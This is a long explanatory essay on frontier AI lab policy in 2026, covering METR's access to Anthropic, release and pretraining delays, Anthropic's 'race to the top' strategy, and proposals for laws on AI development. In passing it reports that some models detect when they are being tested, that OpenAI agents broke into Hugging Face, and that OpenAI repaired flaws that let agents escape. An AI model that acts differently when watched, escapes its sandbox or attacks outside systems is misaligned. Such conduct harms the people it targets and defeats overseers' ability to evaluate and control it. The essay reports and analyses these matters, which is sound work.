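Some models also detect when they are being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, warned that this makes it hard to tell how they would behave in ordinary use. A longer test of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Chan said testers get short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with the companies.

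METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows how much access matters. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the report's evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size and questions. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

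That autumn Anthropic gave METR's researchers much more. For 11 weeks, they could study internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they hadn't expected to find that progress had sped up substantially. By the end, most of them thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Their view of what might slow this progress also changed several times as they learned more. If they had stopped after a week, they might have published a view they later gave up.

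### What the labs did with their time in 2026

After tests find a danger, someone still has to deal with it. Both labs said they made repairs and did other safety work during their delays that year, but outsiders have confirmed little of it.

| What the lab did | What it should protect against | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues | Break-ins and theft of its models | Only Anthropic |
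| Anthropic moved staff to safety and security | Depends on what they work on | Only Anthropic |
| Anthropic worked on its misuse classifiers | Dangerous requests from users | Only Anthropic |
| OpenAI repaired flaws that let agents escape | Agents reaching the internet | Only OpenAI |
| Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview | Attacks using similar models | Partly its partners, who can check flaws in their own software |

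According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it delayed pretraining to better protect its model weights from theft. This protection is useful because a thief could run a stolen model without Anthropic's monitoring, but it wouldn't make the model more honest or less willing to help an attacker. Amodei wrote in a later essay that the delay was also for improving alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

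The number of repairs shows how much work Anthropic did but not how safe its systems are now, because nobody outside the company knows how many flaws remain. A before-and-after comparison of results would be more useful. OpenAI gave one for its protection against distillation, reporting how much less often its own testers can now recover hidden reasoning. That comparison is also self-reported, but it measures a result. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay.

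With Mythos Preview, much of the useful work happened outside the lab. Carlsmith counts making the rest of the world harder to attack as a form of safety progress, and software makers had two months to work on this between the April announcement and general release. The delay protects people only if the repairs reach them before attackers get a similar model. Suppose attackers need four months to get one, while a software maker takes one month to find a flaw and another to fix it. If its customers take up to three more months to install the update, the last of them will be exposed for a month.

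The restrictions must also work. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

### When the model already works inside the lab

Delaying general release keeps a model from customers who would use it for crime and gives the lab time to improve its filters. It doesn't stop the model from causing harm while it is still inside the lab. Nolan reported in July that one of the two OpenAI models involved in that month's attack on Hugging Face was still unreleased. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that release to outsiders is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable and badly behaved model could already do damage during training or internal tests. Axios reports that some testers therefore want to examine models during training.

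A model can also help build its successors before the lab releases it. In September, OpenAI said its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration came from using AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

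Anthropic had not yet released the models behind this acceleration. It had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In Carlsmith's model, the frontier includes everything a developer has built, sold or not. A lab that only delays general release therefore leaves its frontier where it is, and may advance it by using the new model for research. Anthropic's wait addresses this problem directly, but lasts only 14 days.

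Using a new model internally can also make the lab safer. One objection to slowing down, described in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), is that safety research may depend on progress in AI. Researchers need powerful models to study because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful models may also do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still oppose racing, partly because they think it makes safety research less likely to succeed.

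The objection applies more strongly to some delays than to others. If a lab delays general release, its safety researchers can study the new model, but if it delays pretraining, they have only older models to study. They may benefit most from having the new model while capabilities teams don't. Anthropic's 14-day rule aims for this by exempting safety research, though Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

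### How much capability a delay holds back

The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 to 16 points a year, which gives a rough idea of how much new capability a developer puts off if it temporarily stops improving its models.

| Length of delay | At 14 to 16 points a year | At twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.6 to 1.8 points | 3.2 to 3.7 points |
| Four months | 4.7 to 5.3 points | 9.3 to 10.7 points |
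| Six months | 7 to 8 points | 14 to 16 points |

At the usual rate, six weeks amounts to less than two points on the index. The scores are uncertain by more than that, so the effect of a six-week delay would be hard to see. The effect of a four-month delay, about five points, would be easier to see.

But progress is uneven. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated a jump to Mythos Preview that, at 15 points a year, would be worth at least 10 points. A six-week delay just before such a jump would hold back much more than two points, at least during that time.

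The last column of the table reflects METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. At those rates, six weeks would be worth about two to five points. The conversion is rough because Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's index. On that version, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

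METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't accelerated its progress by expanding its training compute faster. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The estimate may instead be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

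The public can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access to and free use of the companies' models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

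If progress has doubled, each week of delay holds back twice as much capability, but safety research also has more to keep up with. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, warns against imagining one pause that solves the problem for good, because each more capable generation needs its own safety work. Let *a* be how many points a year a developer gains at full speed, and *g* how many points a year safety research adds to its safety range, even during pauses. To stay within the range over the long run, the developer can work at full speed for only this share of the time:

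share of time at full speed = *g*/*a*

If *a* is 15 and *g* is 10, the developer can go at full speed two-thirds of the time and has to pause for four months each year. If *a* doubles and *g* doesn't, it has to pause for eight months. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, the pause goes back to four months.

Nobody knows whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as other AI research. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and its researchers were less sure about broader ones. Some safety work is well specified, such as finding flaws in software. But it is much harder to check whether a model is honest or only behaves well during tests, so AI may help less with that. Carlsmith has high hopes for automated safety research, because human researchers are too few and too slow, but he points out that the AI would need time too.

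Even a small gain in safety could justify a delay. Carlsmith considers a case where every developer waits and safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would eventually prevent all human deaths. About 0.75% of people die each year, so for people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a fatal AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. For a six-week delay, the threshold is about 0.09 points. If only one lab waits, its rivals carry on, so the delay postpones fewer of these benefits but also removes less of the risk.

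## Does a "race to the top" need a lead and profits?

A lab that delays a release on its own does little about the dangers its rivals create, unless it can persuade them to be more careful too. Anthropic has tried to do this since 2021 with a strategy it calls the race to the top, which keeps it at or near the frontier and is very expensive. If the strategy works, one lab's lead and money can make the whole industry safer, but otherwise Anthropic has mostly added another strong competitor to the race.

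### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put safety first. In a 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic said it builds large models itself partly for research, because some safety problems may appear only in powerful systems and researchers who study only weak ones could miss them.

Amodei (2026) argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if careful people refuse to build AI, either humanity loses its benefits or authoritarian governments get it instead, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore chose a "middle way". It aimed to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would start to compete on safety.

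That essay appeared in September. In the second part, published at the end of November, Amodei describes the strategy as setting an example and using market-like forces to make other companies follow it. He denies that it is a rush to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one. A lab that wants to set an example mainly needs its rivals' attention, so a long lead matters less to it than to a lab that only wants to finish first.

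Amodei expects Anthropic's example to work in three ways. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract good staff, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices. And detailed public reports on risks help outsiders oversee the industry. He claims a company run like this can leave the world with less risk from AI than if the company had never existed.

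### How a practice spreads

Amodei's main example is hiring. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits join because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

In a reply to the November essay, Zvi calls this a "cool dynamic" but worries that it could mislead rivals, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice whether or not they care about it. Amodei gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often a rival changed its behaviour.

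A simple calculation shows which practices should spread most easily. Suppose that a rival will lose *n* recruits to Anthropic each year if it doesn't copy a practice, that each is worth *v* to it, and that copying costs *c* a year. It gains by copying if

*n* × *v* > *c*

According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. Suppose each recruit is worth $5 million. A rival would then copy the practice if it would otherwise lose more than 40 recruits a year. It would copy a six-week delay that cost $2 billion, the middle estimate for Anthropic, only if it would otherwise lose more than 400 recruits. A rival that keeps releasing models may also win customers from the lab that waits. Competition for recruits and customers therefore favours cheap safety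 practices and can discourage expensive ones.

A lead should increase *n*, because many researchers want to work on the best models. Amodei thinks the leading company can pull others upward "with more force", although he adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. A leader also gets more attention from governments and customers.

Money matters because the first lab to adopt a practice pays for it before knowing whether anyone will follow. Labs also need money for the salaries and computing power that keep them near the frontier. This money can come from investors instead of profits. Investors covered these costs for years, and Anthropic was still making an operating loss in early 2026.

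### Practices that other labs adopted

Written safety policies are the strongest example of copying. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. The same month, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish similar policies.

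Anthropic had neither a lead nor profits in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was still the best model. So this practice spread without either. However, Anthropic wasn't the only influence. The British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had also helped develop the idea.

Outside testing is even harder to credit to one company. *Coordinated Pausing* notes that OpenAI gave ARC Evals early access to GPT-4 and Anthropic did the same with Claude. Both models came out on the same day, so it isn't clear which company was following the other.

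Anthropic was in a much stronger position in September 2026, when it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed Amodei's whole plan. The White House accord that six companies signed later that month recommended similar steps.

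OpenAI had its own reasons to agree. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and METR had already investigated the attack. Zvi reports that neither lab has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

In September, Altman said OpenAI now also writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make its models much more capable. He hoped other labs would build on this, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic has since begun to assess the risks of training and using models internally, though nobody has shown that it got the idea from OpenAI.

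### Costly delays

There is less evidence that rivals copy delays. When Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022, the public didn't know, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime.

The limited release of Mythos Preview may have had more influence. OpenAI later offered GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon. But OpenAI soon sold Astra to ordinary customers, whereas Anthropic had gone nine weeks without general sales. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic, it avoided most of the lost sales. It may also have been repeating its own approach from 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages.

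Pauses in training don't fit the pattern either. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September, both times after failures of its own security, and before Anthropic put off its pretraining. In November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite the public calls to slow down.

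OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* responds to similar concerns by proposing common standards rather than a new delay. Developers would have to justify their safeguards at each capability threshold, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

OpenAI didn't say where the first threshold should be or when the system should start. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the company also didn't say who would check the labs or what would happen to one that broke the rules. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity, the company's preferred measure, is hard to compare between labs.

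The statement also shows a limit to the race to the top. If recruits and customers rewarded delays well enough, careful developers wouldn't need shared standards to protect them from their competitors.

### Does the strategy make the race faster?

Amodei accepts that a leading lab speeds up the whole field, and calls this a "real tension". Zvi argues that Anthropic encourages two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks the safety gains don't justify encouraging the second race, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence.

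Carlsmith's distinction between capabilities and the safety range helps show when the bargain is worthwhile. Suppose that without Anthropic, the industry's capabilities would grow by 12 points a year and its safety range by 6. Developers could then work at full speed half of the time without leaving the range. If Anthropic's presence raises these figures to 15 and 9, they could do so 60% of the time. If it raises them to 15 and 7, the share falls to 47%. The bargain is therefore worthwhile only if Anthropic's presence speeds up safety by a larger proportion than capabilities, and nobody has measured either effect.

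In the early years, Anthropic could say that others were racing anyway, since Google declared its "code red" before Anthropic had a product on the market. That argument is weaker now. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and office tools, and its annualized revenue at the end of November was nearly 20% below its own forecast. Anthropic's success adds to the pressure on OpenAI to release its next models quickly, whatever example Anthropic sets on safety.

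Zvi also asks why Anthropic needs to lead at all, since Amodei admits that a lab can influence others from second place. The spread of safety policies after 2023 supports his point. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's caution depends on its distance from the second team, so even a careful lab close behind gives the leader a reason to hurry. A lab far behind would avoid this but attract fewer recruits and less attention. A close follower could reduce the pressure by convincing the leader that it won't try to overtake, but that would be hard for a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares to investors who expect it to grow.

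### When the careful lab lowers its own standards

Labs can copy weaker standards as well as stronger ones. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both added clauses about rivals' conduct to their safety policies in early 2025. A year later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to wait and adopted a promise that depends partly on having a lead. Anthropic gave competition as a reason, though there is no proof that it was copying the other two labs. Its behaviour didn't clearly get worse, since it held back Mythos Preview two months after dropping the pledge.

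Critics have also compared Amodei's essays with what Anthropic asks politicians to do. In June he called for rules that would block or reverse the release of models that aren't safe enough, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft bill, which then leaked. The bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, and would have overridden some state laws.

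In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi thought the federal standard was too weak to justify this. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. If the draft was Anthropic's opening offer, it was a cautious one for a company that hopes to raise standards.

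### Who gains from a slowdown

Some opponents think Anthropic mainly wants to protect its position. The American Conservative argues that strict rules would create a cartel, because only large companies could afford to comply. It also suggests that open models may be the biggest long-term threat to closed labs. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

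The labs have made this suspicion more plausible. Inc. Russia reports that after the release of Kimi K3, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic forecasting, said open models like it could undermine the leading labs' business model. A lab that complains about the danger of open models therefore also has a commercial reason to want fewer of them. In July, Altman said the hard part was finding a way to slow down without shutting out competitors or appearing to collude.

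Lawmakers can exempt small companies. An article in Lawfare describes proposals that apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, though start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden.

The effect also depends on the rule. Expensive audits would favour rich companies. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would mostly delay the leaders, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones. If followers could keep using less advanced models for research without waiting, they would have time to catch up. Anthropic may gain from some of its proposals, but this one could shrink its lead.

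### Should Anthropic pause alone?

Some people who worry about AI want Anthropic to stop improving its models whether or not anyone else does. The usual objection is that a less careful company would overtake it. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that this objection ignores how other people would react to a pause. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, called for a German AI safety institute, which the post's author had thought unlikely. A pause might prompt governments to do more.

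*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a short story, imagines a voluntary pause by Anthropic. Companies rarely stop selling a profitable product unless a scandal or a regulator forces them to, so people might take a voluntary halt more seriously than another warning. Gan's race model offers some support for acting alone. In the model, one lab that held back reduced risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would have, because its rivals slowed down a little too.

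However, a pause might not persuade anyone. In the discussion of *Anthropic's Pause*, a commenter argued that people wouldn't believe a vague warning that the models were dangerous, so Anthropic would need striking evidence. The alarm raised by a pause would also have most of its effect at the start, while the damage to Anthropic would keep growing. After a year, Anthropic might have no frontier model to study, and fewer people would want to work there or hear its advice. If governments hadn't acted by then, it would have given up much of its influence for little benefit.

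In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Lawfare explains that each lab could believe it was more careful than the others, and none could be confident that the rest would stop. Because no lab paused, the episode doesn't show how rivals would have responded to one that did.

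Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. But he still opposes stopping altogether, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that whenever one developer discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, every frontier developer should pause certain work until they have dealt with it. The lab that found the danger would have less reason to hide it, because reporting it wouldn't put that lab behind.

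### Why Amodei wants a law

One lab's good example can't protect the public from a company that refuses to follow it. Amodei argues that even one company breaking its voluntary promises could endanger the public, InfoCom reports. He therefore thinks only a law can ensure that every company complies, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Johnson describes two ways Amodei would let the government slow development. It could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block new models until their safeguards improve. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

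The hypothetical Lab B has plenty of money, but its rival is only two weeks behind, so it can't finish four months of safety tests without losing its lead. If a common rule made the rival wait four months too, Lab B could finish the tests without a longer lead, because it would still be two weeks ahead.

Lab A has a different problem, because its $300 million would run out after three months. A common rule wouldn't give it more money, but fewer customers would leave if they couldn't get a better model elsewhere. If that cut its losses from $100 million to $60 million a month, its money would last five months, long enough to finish the tests. A law can therefore replace a lead, but it only reduces the need for spare cash. Small developers might still need help to survive a long wait.

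An American law wouldn't make Chinese labs wait. Amodei proposes widening the American lead with tighter chip controls, which would give American companies time to be careful. The New Indian Express objects that a laggard may race harder when the leader slows down, as happens in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when the lead is long. The laggard in that model stops racing when its fear of a disaster grows, so sharing evidence about incidents with China may matter as much as restricting its access to chips.

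An international speed limit would also be hard to check. Satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside the labs could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in, and it hasn't welcomed the idea so far. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and President Trump also rejected a slowdown.
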